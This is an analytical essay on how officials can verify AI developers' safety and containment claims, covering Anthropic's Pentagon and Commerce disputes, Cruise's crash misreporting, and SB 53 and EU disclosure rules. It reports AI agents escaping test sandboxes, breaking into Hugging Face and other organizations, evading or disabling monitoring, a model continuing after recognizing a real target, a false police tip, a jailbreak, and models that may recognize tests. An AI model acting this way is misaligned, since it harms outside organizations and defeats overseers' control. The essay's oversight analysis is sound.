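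These statements were self-interested, since Anthropic expected the government's measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026. They still deserve a lot of weight, because the Pentagon had the means and the motive to contradict them. Its own staff and contractors ran the systems, and it was auditing those systems for malicious intrusions. It produced no contrary evidence and instead changed its argument. Michael's second declaration, a week after the first, dropped the shut-off claim and discussed only new versions of the model. The government's lawyers later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

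The government's new concern was that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behavior into a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, and that it had given no reason to think its tests were inadequate. That was enough to decide the case, but it is less reassuring technically, because some models can recognize a test, and a developer that wanted to hide a behavior would try to make it appear only outside one. The Pentagon would face this risk with any developer, however, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

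### What the appeals court decided

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the view that Claude was a security risk. He relied heavily on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into its models. For example, Claude will not help to make biological weapons, and it learns to follow a constitution, a set of principles that Anthropic wrote. Katsas added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

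The admission is solid evidence, since it hurt Anthropic's case and nobody disputes it. The refusals are weaker evidence. The only ones the California court described happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the file suggests the agency was unhappy with the result.

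Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. The California file seems to describe the same episode. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the operation, and the file doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's reliability. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The incident can therefore be read as evidence that the vendor might interfere or as only an inquiry.

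The two courts disagree less about the technical facts than their results suggest. Anthropic may be unable to access or change a running model and still have decided, months earlier, what that model will refuse. If an official asks whether Anthropic "controls" Claude, either yes or no could be a truthful answer. It is better to ask separately about control before and after delivery, as the D.C. Circuit did in April when it listed the issues for the parties to address. The Pentagon could also have measured the refusals itself by giving Claude Gov a sample of lawful military tasks and counting how many it declined.

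The statutes differ too. The one before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The second could more easily cover restrictions that a company announces openly. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority took key definitions from a dictionary, although Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

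Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", while her two colleagues stressed that Claude was an unpredictable black box, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, indicates that she dissented over the definition of a supply-chain risk. It says she argued that Anthropic met the definition, but a "not" is almost certainly missing from that sentence.

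The government's best argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is that a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that Lin had given this uncertainty too little weight. Thayer, whose think tank is close to the administration's views, had filed a brief on the government's side. A commander does need to know what a tool will do, but the Pentagon could have dealt with this by buying another model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

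On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree. For now, one designation is unlawful and the other stands.

### Was the government punishing Anthropic?

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, violating the First Amendment. She relied mostly on the officials' own words. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."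 He would probably not have written that if he believed Anthropic was likely to sabotage a military operation.

The appeals court rejected the First Amendment claim because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting regulation. The timing partly supports this view, since Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without penalty. But Anthropic's restrictions were also years old, and the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force. The government also told the California court that it would have worried about secret changes whatever the contract said, so signing would not have removed the supposed risk.

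Whether the government retaliated against Anthropic does not settle the technical dispute. Officials can be right that a product is dangerous even if they are punishing the company for its opinions, and they can make an honest technical mistake without wanting to punish anyone. Lin reasonably treated the weakness of the technical claims as one sign of a hidden motive. But an official elsewhere who wants to know whether Anthropic can switch off Claude should consult the declarations rather than the finding of retaliation.

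### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second dispute began on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Mythos 5 had been available only to vetted organizations because it was good at finding security flaws in software. Masnick (2026), on the blog Techdirt, describes Fable 5 as a model of the same class with extra guardrails for the general public.

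The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) wrote that the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon, and that the White House worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and had money to lose from a ban, which makes its warning somewhat easier to believe.

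Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order. In that report, someone asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, already known ones. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak.

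Anthropic did not deny that the jailbreak worked. It said that every developer's safeguards have such gaps, and that what matters is whether a jailbreak is narrow, unlocking a few answers, or universal, unlocking a wide range of hacking abilities. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had helped to test Fable for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Because people had searched for one, this is stronger evidence than Jensen Huang's remark that there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling.

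The comparison with rival models is also unusually easy to check. A government tester with the code and access to GPT-5.5 could repeat it in an afternoon. Even if the result matched Anthropic's account, it would show only that this demonstration was harmless. Officials also needed to know what a more skilled attacker could get from Fable with the same trick, and the few minor flaws in the demonstration show only the minimum. Anthropic also believed, but did not know, that it was answering the right report. If officials had seen something worse, its reply did not address their concern, and outsiders could not tell whether they had.

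The order lasted less than three weeks. Commerce first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that he was lifting them after Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised to work with the government on how it releases future models and to disclose malicious use of these two. It added that BIS had revised its evaluation of the diversion risk and that Commerce could bring the restrictions back. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had also added safeguards.

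This outcome doesn't show who was right. The new safeguards may have fixed a dangerous jailbreak, or the jailbreak may have been trivial and Anthropic may have added them because it was losing customers each day its best models were unavailable. Lutnick's public explanation, reported in Fortune (Bove, 2026), was that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That explanation describes a negotiation and doesn't address whether GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

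### Strong claims and weak claims

A developer can gain by exaggerating what its models can do or by playing it down, depending on the decision officials are making. Claims of strong capabilities attract customers and investors. They can also support strict rules, which a large developer can afford to follow more easily than a small rival can. Claims of weak capabilities help the developer avoid restrictions on its own product. Anthropic and the government each made both kinds of claim within a few months.

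| Claim | Speaker | Gain if believed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude is not safe for lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, winter 2025–26 | Keeps its contract terms |
| Claude has "exquisite capabilities" | Hegseth, February 2026 | Supports compelling Anthropic to supply it |
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Michael, March 2026 | Supports the designation |
| Mythos is very good at finding security flaws | Anthropic, April 2026 | Attracts customers; supports strict rules |
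| The jailbreak showed nothing that rivals lack | Anthropic, June 2026 | Ends the Commerce order |

Masnick wrote that Anthropic's talk about Mythos was either the greatest marketing hype ever or an appropriate level of caution, depending on one's perspective, and guessed that the truth lay in between. The April and June claims are compatible, because the April claim was about the whole model and the June claim was about what one jailbreak had released. An official who remembered only the April warning would have found the June reply suspicious, while one who had heard only the June reply might have thought Mythos ordinary.

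Anthropic's June statement also supported a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Anthropic would cope with such a law better than most companies because it can already arrange thousands of hours of testing. But it endorsed this power on the same day that officials were using a version of it against Anthropic's own product, which makes the endorsement more credible than it would be in an ordinary lobbying paper.

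The warning about Mythos seems to have prompted officials to act. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model before letting anyone outside the company use it. It announced the model on April 7, along with a program to use it to defend software, and Amodei discussed it with the White House on April 17. Around then, according to news reports that Anthropic gave the California court, the White House budget office began setting up protocols for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA started to deploy it.

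The court described these events in order without saying that the briefings caused what followed, though they probably did, at least in part. In February the president had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic, and although an injunction had suspended that order in March, nothing obliged agencies to start using a new Anthropic product. Anthropic again gained from being believed, since it was both presenting a danger and offering the remedy. But it gave government partners access to the model, so they could check whether it was as good as the company claimed.

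### When the government makes the claim

In both disputes, the government's claims were at least as hard to check as Anthropic's. Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, who had no stake in the negotiations. Michael said his office had taken over the work for AI because of its expertise, but an official who is negotiating with a company has an interest in how dangerous the company looks.

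Other agencies had even less information. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude right after Trump's order of February 27, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it on February 28. Michael's memo was dated March 2, so these agencies cannot have weighed its reasoning. Congress received little more information. The law required Hegseth to tell its committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures.

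Secrecy explains little about why the government withheld evidence in these disputes, although it can be a good reason to do so. The government eventually filed its entire record of the designation on the court's public docket. In June, officials had reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but much less reason to keep the details from Anthropic, which needed them to fix the problem.

The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had given Anthropic a fair chance to reply. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had promptly notified the company and explained its reasons. In its brief for that appeal, Anthropic (2026) said that a determination dated March 3 did not reach it until March 19. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake. Courts normally defer to officials on national security, so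 the Pentagon would have risked little by asking first. Its engineers could have asked Anthropic the shut-off question in writing and checked the answer against the systems they were already running.

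## Safety and containment: what Cruise, OpenAI and Anthropic reported

Safety claims are easiest to judge after an accident, when investigators can compare what a company told officials with what its employees knew at the time. Investigators have finished that comparison for Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, whose car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. They have barely begun it for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organizations' computers in 2026.

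### What Cruise told regulators

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The next day, Cruise briefed officials from agencies including the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. Cruise employees planned to play a video of the whole event and rely on it to show what had happened. They did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that bad internet connections had probably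 kept some officials from seeing the full video clearly.

The DMV said that the footage Cruise showed had ended when the car first stopped. It said it had heard about the dragging from another government agency and had received the full video only on October 13, after asking for it. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video. Both sides may have been honest, if the video froze on one screen and not on the other. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

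Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the briefings, but it did not find that they had set out to deceive officials. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said staff were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise's car for the first collision. Cruise paid for the investigation and had an interest in looking incompetent rather than dishonest, so the finding about intent deserves some caution. The employee count is more reliable because it made Cruise look worse.

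Cruise's written reports got it into more trouble than its briefings. Its crash reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. California's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services, had already collected $112,500. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. Its chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

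The officials at the briefings did not need special expertise to find out what had happened. If one of them had asked for a copy of the video, or asked what the car did after it stopped, Cruise would have had to lie or disclose the dragging that same day.

### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported that the models had been told to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days.

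Bonta says OpenAI was misleading when it said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (sealed-off computer systems) strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. He says OpenAI also assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. He alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

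The best evidence against the assurance of constant oversight comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack days later. If OpenAI had been watching constantly, it would have known before then. But the claim also helps OpenAI, because it implies that nobody there knowingly let the attack continue.

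Freedman and Hadfield (2026) gave a slightly different account in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. They wrote that Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity and that OpenAI "says it noticed as well". Perhaps OpenAI's staff saw something odd in their own systems without connecting it to Hugging Face. The times of OpenAI's internal alerts, and of the first employee's response to each, would resolve this.

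Those records would also test a more serious allegation, that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI would have known it had a problem only if it ignored the signs, and Bonta's wording suggests that his office does not yet know whether it did.

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At his press conference, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). A listener could take this to mean 80 attacks on that scale, which the complaint does not allege. It does allege several other intrusions, including one into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information and one in which agents gained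 administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

OpenAI probably did lose control at least that often, because the admission was damaging to the company. The number could be much higher under a looser definition. Axios reported in September that researchers inside and outside OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of cases of models bypassing their guardrails or trying to evade monitoring, most with no known harm. To interpret the figure of 80, an official needs to know what OpenAI counted as a loss of control and who did the counting.

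Bonta says he tried to find out. He alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is right, OpenAI gave the state a total without the list of incidents an investigator would need to check it.

OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller version of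 the statement, in which the company said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further misbehavior by its models.

Most of this can be checked, and it counts in OpenAI's favor when judging its conduct after July, but it does not show that the earlier assurances were true. OpenAI also cannot defend itself by pointing out that other labs have the same problem, because Bonta accuses it of telling the public that it had the problem under control. The figure of 80 is not disputed in the quoted statement.

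### The other states and the Federal Trade Commission

In the first weeks, state officials depended on what the two companies had published. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion. They based their warning of possible lawbreaking on "facts already in the public record", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. His press release described an investigation into OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight", a conclusion he could hardly have reached before the company answered. California said in September that it was investigating.

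At least eight states were suing OpenAI by the time California filed, but over ChatGPT's effects on its users. According to Boone, these states allege that the chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, and OpenAI replied in October that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. Florida sued first, in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's office alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings.

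If Florida proves that OpenAI suppressed warnings, it will have shown that the company kept quiet about a known danger, though a different product risk. The evidence is also easier to get, because millions of people use ChatGPT and a state can collect their conversations from them or their families. Nobody outside OpenAI could have recorded what its experimental agents did in a sandbox.

*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, gives the chronology of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers. The FTC, which polices deceptive business practices, opened the inquiry in the summer, before OpenAI's July 21 announcement, so the Hugging Face intrusion was not the cause. The agency confirmed the investigation on September 30. The New York Post reported that the agency was drafting orders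 to compel documents and testimony from executives. The FTC also plans to ask METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, for information.

The FTC has not said whether it suspects deception. If it does, a company may not be able to defend itself by saying that it never checked its claim, because the agency expects a business to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Brinsa points out that "sandboxed" or "isolated" may be a harmless description in one document and a testable claim in another. Anthropic wrote that a model had no internet access in a test prompt, which is not advertising, but the same words might be advertising in a sales presentation to a bank.

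### Anthropic's search of its own records

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff started to review transcripts of hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. That day they saw signs that Claude had reached the internet, and they stopped all such tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On July 27 Anthropic notified Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environments, and tried to contact the three organizations that its models had broken into. It reached two, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic published its account on July 30. The account does not mention notifying any government agency, so most officials probably learned of the break-ins along with the public.

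In every test, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models entered real systems and, at least at first, treated them as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

The instructions are fairly good evidence that Anthropic believed its tests were sealed. Nobody wrote them to impress a regulator, and Anthropic had little reason to mislead its own model about the network. The evidence isn't conclusive, since such tests are full of invented companies and documents. But Anthropic had not confirmed that the tests were sealed. It now says that checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs in real time, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly would have helped. In four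 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its written reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, but carried on. Anthropic had that reasoning on file and, by its own account, nobody had noticed it.

An outside inspector might not have noticed it either. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to break-ins. An inspector who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs in full would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Searching the network logs for connections to outside addresses would have been far quicker, if the inspector had access to the logs.

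Parts of the account are self-interested. Anthropic says it found the incidents through a "proactive" review, but it began the review only after a rival's announcement. It also classes them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. The models did get out in different ways, but the classification is more doubtful for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had recognized a real target. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realized its target was real, and the company is properly cautious about reading a trend into three incidents. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. Independent testers could check this by rerunning the same tests in a sealed environment with those safeguards switched on.

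### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The July search covered hacking tests in which the model was not supposed to be online, but not tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 visited randomly chosen web pages and made up tasks to perform on them. On July 18 the model came upon a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the perpetrator's description, though the page contained no description.

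Anthropic disclosed on October 9 that its Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had told the model never to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not told it to avoid forms. The police said they had flagged the tip as spam and not passed it on to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for taking two months to tell them.

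The police had the tip from the first day, which is unusual in these cases. They could see that it was worthless, but only Anthropic could tell them that an AI model had written it. They called the delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Judging that delay requires separate dates for detection and reporting. If an Anthropic employee first read the transcript in September and called the police that week, the company was slow to detect the tip, but if someone read it in July, the company knew about the tip and delayed reporting it.

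In the same report, Anthropic described models that had exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to get data that websites sell. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This makes it harder to run the realistic tests the company needs, and it amounts to an admission that the monitoring had not been reliable before. An official who had read the July account as a full list of Claude's unauthorized actions would have been wrong, although Anthropic had not said the list was complete.

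### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office is questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic. Much like Bonta, it has the companies' own accounts and wants the material they are based on.

The Commission's power to insist on answers may depend on Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on an AI model before the model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the break-ins happened during this kind of work. If they are right, the companies may have had no duty under the Act to contain the models or report the incidents, and the Commission would have little basis for a fine.

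The argument is strongest for models that nobody outside the company could use, such as the internal research model in one of Anthropic's three incidents. It is weaker for OpenAI because, as Freedman and Hadfield note, one of the models that entered Hugging Face had already been released to the public. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version with reduced safeguards, which it had never sold. The Commission would then have to decide whether that version is a separate model.

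The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose, to gather data. The models did get outside the laboratory, but by accident, so their escape fits this definition badly. The lawmakers seem to have considered companies that choose to test in public and companies that test only in the laboratory, but not a laboratory test that accidentally extends outside it.

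Developers remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so their tests before release can be more dangerous to outsiders than the finished product. Yet under a broad reading of the exemption, the Act would apply fully only once the safeguards were back on.

### Who knew, who did not look and who did not tell

The dates show how differently information reached officials.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | How officials learned |
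|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | October 2, 2023 | Within hours | California's DMV heard from another agency |
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face | July 2026 | Disputed | State attorneys general cited public facts |
| Claude models enter three organizations | From April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | Anthropic published an account on July 30 |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | July 18, 2026 | Within about two months | Anthropic told the police |

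Cruise knew about the dragging when it briefed regulators and did not tell them. Investigators could establish this because so many employees had discussed it in the hours before the briefings that no one could plausibly claim the Cruise staff who attended hadn't heard.

Anthropic says it did not look until July, and then told the victims within three days of finding the break-ins and the public within six. The account is credible, partly because it is embarrassing. But a company that had found the break-ins in May and concealed them would also have had a reason to say it found them in July, because carelessness looks less bad than concealment. Anthropic's systems presumably record who opened which transcript and when. An official who doubts the account should ask for those records, which would be hard to falsify without leaving traces.

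Before the attack, OpenAI either failed to look or saw the signs and ignored them, and the evidence made public so far does not show which. Afterwards it did look, since it arrived at a count of more than 80. California alleges that OpenAI then failed to disclose what it had found. That allegation is unproven, and a company may have lawful grounds to redact documents or resist part of a subpoena. A judge who reads the unredacted versions will be able to say whether OpenAI had such grounds.

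Officials also affect what companies choose to look for. OpenAI's own count became the most prominent figure in the case against it, and Bonta's complaint also cites its October disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A developer that had never counted would have had no number to hand over, which gives companies a reason not to look. Officials can weaken this incentive by treating companies that promptly admit a problem more leniently than those that find one and withhold it. To do so, they have to learn what the company found, and California says that OpenAI has refused to tell the state.

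## Getting the claim in a form that can be checked

The disputed assurances in these cases were short and general. Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of diversion, and California alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control over its tests. An official can't check statements like these because they leave out what the company examined, when and how. The official should first have the company replace each one with several narrower claims. Each claim should come with its scope, date, method, evidence and known gaps, and the name of a person who answers for it.

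### An exporter with "no evidence of diversion"

In an invented example, an American exporter has sold 10,000 licensed chips to a foreign cloud firm. The chips are in 1,250 servers, eight in each, and the firm says it has divided the servers equally among five data centers. The last chips arrived in March 2026. In December the exporter applies to sell the same firm more chips and writes, "We have no evidence of diversion."

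The licensing officer first asks whether anyone has inspected the servers in person. In June, the exporter's staff visited data centers 1 and 2, which should hold 500 servers with 4,000 chips. Nobody visited data centers 3, 4 and 5, which should hold the other 6,000 chips. At the two sites they visited, the staff drew 50 serial numbers at random from the exporter's delivery records and asked to see each server. This works better than choosing servers on the spot, since an inspector who walks along the racks can choose only servers that are still there.

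The officer then asks how likely the search was to find missing servers. If 25 of the 500 servers at the two sites had been missing, the sample would have had about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence about data centers 1 and 2 in June, but no evidence about the other three. The cloud firm also chose the sites and had two weeks' notice, and a firm that had sold some of its servers would have steered visitors away from the sites where they were missing.

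The exporter could have learned much more from the same number of checks by drawing its 50 serial numbers from all 1,250 servers. If 125 servers, holding 1,000 chips in total, had been missing, the chance of catching at least one would have been above 99%. The chance would have been only about a third if ten servers had been missing.

The exporter could truthfully write "we have no evidence of diversion" after sampling from the whole list, after visiting two sites the customer chose, or after doing nothing. Evidence that there was no diversion requires a search that would probably have found it if there had been any. Only the sample from the whole list meets that standard, and only for a large diversion.

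Counting servers also doesn't show who rents their computing power. The officer should ask for a separate claim about the cloud firm's customers, even if the exporter can only answer that it doesn't know who they are.

The same questions work on claims about containment. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI gave an assurance of strict control. To make that assurance checkable, a regulator can ask whether the test machines had any route to the internet, who was watching the agents and at what hours, how long an alert took to reach a person, and how often agents had already got out.

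### One page, filled in twice

The officer can put all this on a single page. Both sets of answers below rest on the same facts.

| Field | Evasive answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | We have no evidence of diversion | We asked to see 50 servers and saw all 50 |
| Scope | Our global customer base | 500 of 1,250 servers, at data centers 1 and 2 |
| Date | Ongoing | June 9–12, 2026 |
| Method | Industry-leading compliance program | Random draw of serial numbers from our delivery records; staff read each serial plate |
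| Who chose what to check | Risk-based selection | The customer chose the sites, with two weeks' notice; we drew the serial numbers |
| Evidence | Available on request | Attached: the list, 50 photographs, staff notes |
| Problems found | Not applicable | Four servers at data center 2 were not in their racks; the customer produced them the next day |
| Known gaps | None identified | Data centers 3, 4 and 5 (6,000 chips); small losses; anything since June 12; who rents the computing power |
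| Who answers for this | Global trade compliance team | A named vice president, with a telephone number |

With the good answers, the officer can look at the photographs, ask where the four servers had been overnight, and send someone to data centers 3, 4 and 5. The evasive answers give the officer nothing to test, even though each could be true. "None identified", for example, is accurate if nobody looked for a gap.

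The good answers also make the exporter look worse. If the officer refuses this application because of the 6,000 unchecked chips and approves one from a rival that admitted no gaps, exporters will soon stop admitting gaps. An officer should send back a vague form, or treat each vague entry as the worst gap that an honest company might have had to admit.

A named person who must sign a claim has a reason to read the evidence first, and investigators know whom to interview later. Cruise might have told officials about the dragging if the company's account had required a signature from one of the many employees who knew of it.

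Getting a claim in writing is worthwhile even when nobody can check it yet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because officials could later use the written record against them. This argument is too optimistic about deterrence, since Cruise filed a false crash report despite that risk. But prosecutors could charge Cruise because the false account was in a report. A form works best when false entries carry a penalty, and whether they do depends on the legal duty behind the form.

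### California's frameworks and transparency reports

Laws already require some of these fields. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its more extensive requirements apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they approach ten topics. The topics include how they decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they then apply, how they use outside evaluators, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage the risks of using models internally. Officials can use the framework to learn what a developer promised, but they need other records to find out whether it kept the promise.

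When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. Every covered developer must give seven basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. The law does not require the names of the tests, the methods, the scores, the dates, a list of tests that went badly or anyone's signature.

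A developer can replace the quarterly schedule for its confidential summaries on internal models with another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The bill grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had commissioned. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach with independent checks on safety claims. The legislature adopted much of the recommended disclosure but, as Kwon and Casper point out, no mechanism for independent verification.

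### The European model report

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer that signs the Code to send the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. This report is much closer to the exporter's good answers. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must supply all results relevant to the model's systemic risks (the large-scale dangers that the Act covers). It must also explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the model's scores compare with people's scores. Finally, it must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, or justify having used none.

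The developer must also include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced in each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Samples let an official see what happened in a test, but five are far too few to reveal rare behavior such as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. The developer also draws the samples itself. The AI Office could instead ask for a numbered list of all runs and draw the samples from it.

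The developer decides which results are relevant, and the required contents do not include a named person who vouches for the report.

### Incident reports

Incident reports are forms too, and the two systems differ sharply.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Serious disruption of infrastructure, cyberattacks, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
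| Deadline after discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cyberattack |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Start and end dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, response, root cause, related patterns such as near misses |
| Follow-up | The developer may amend its report | Updates at least every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution |

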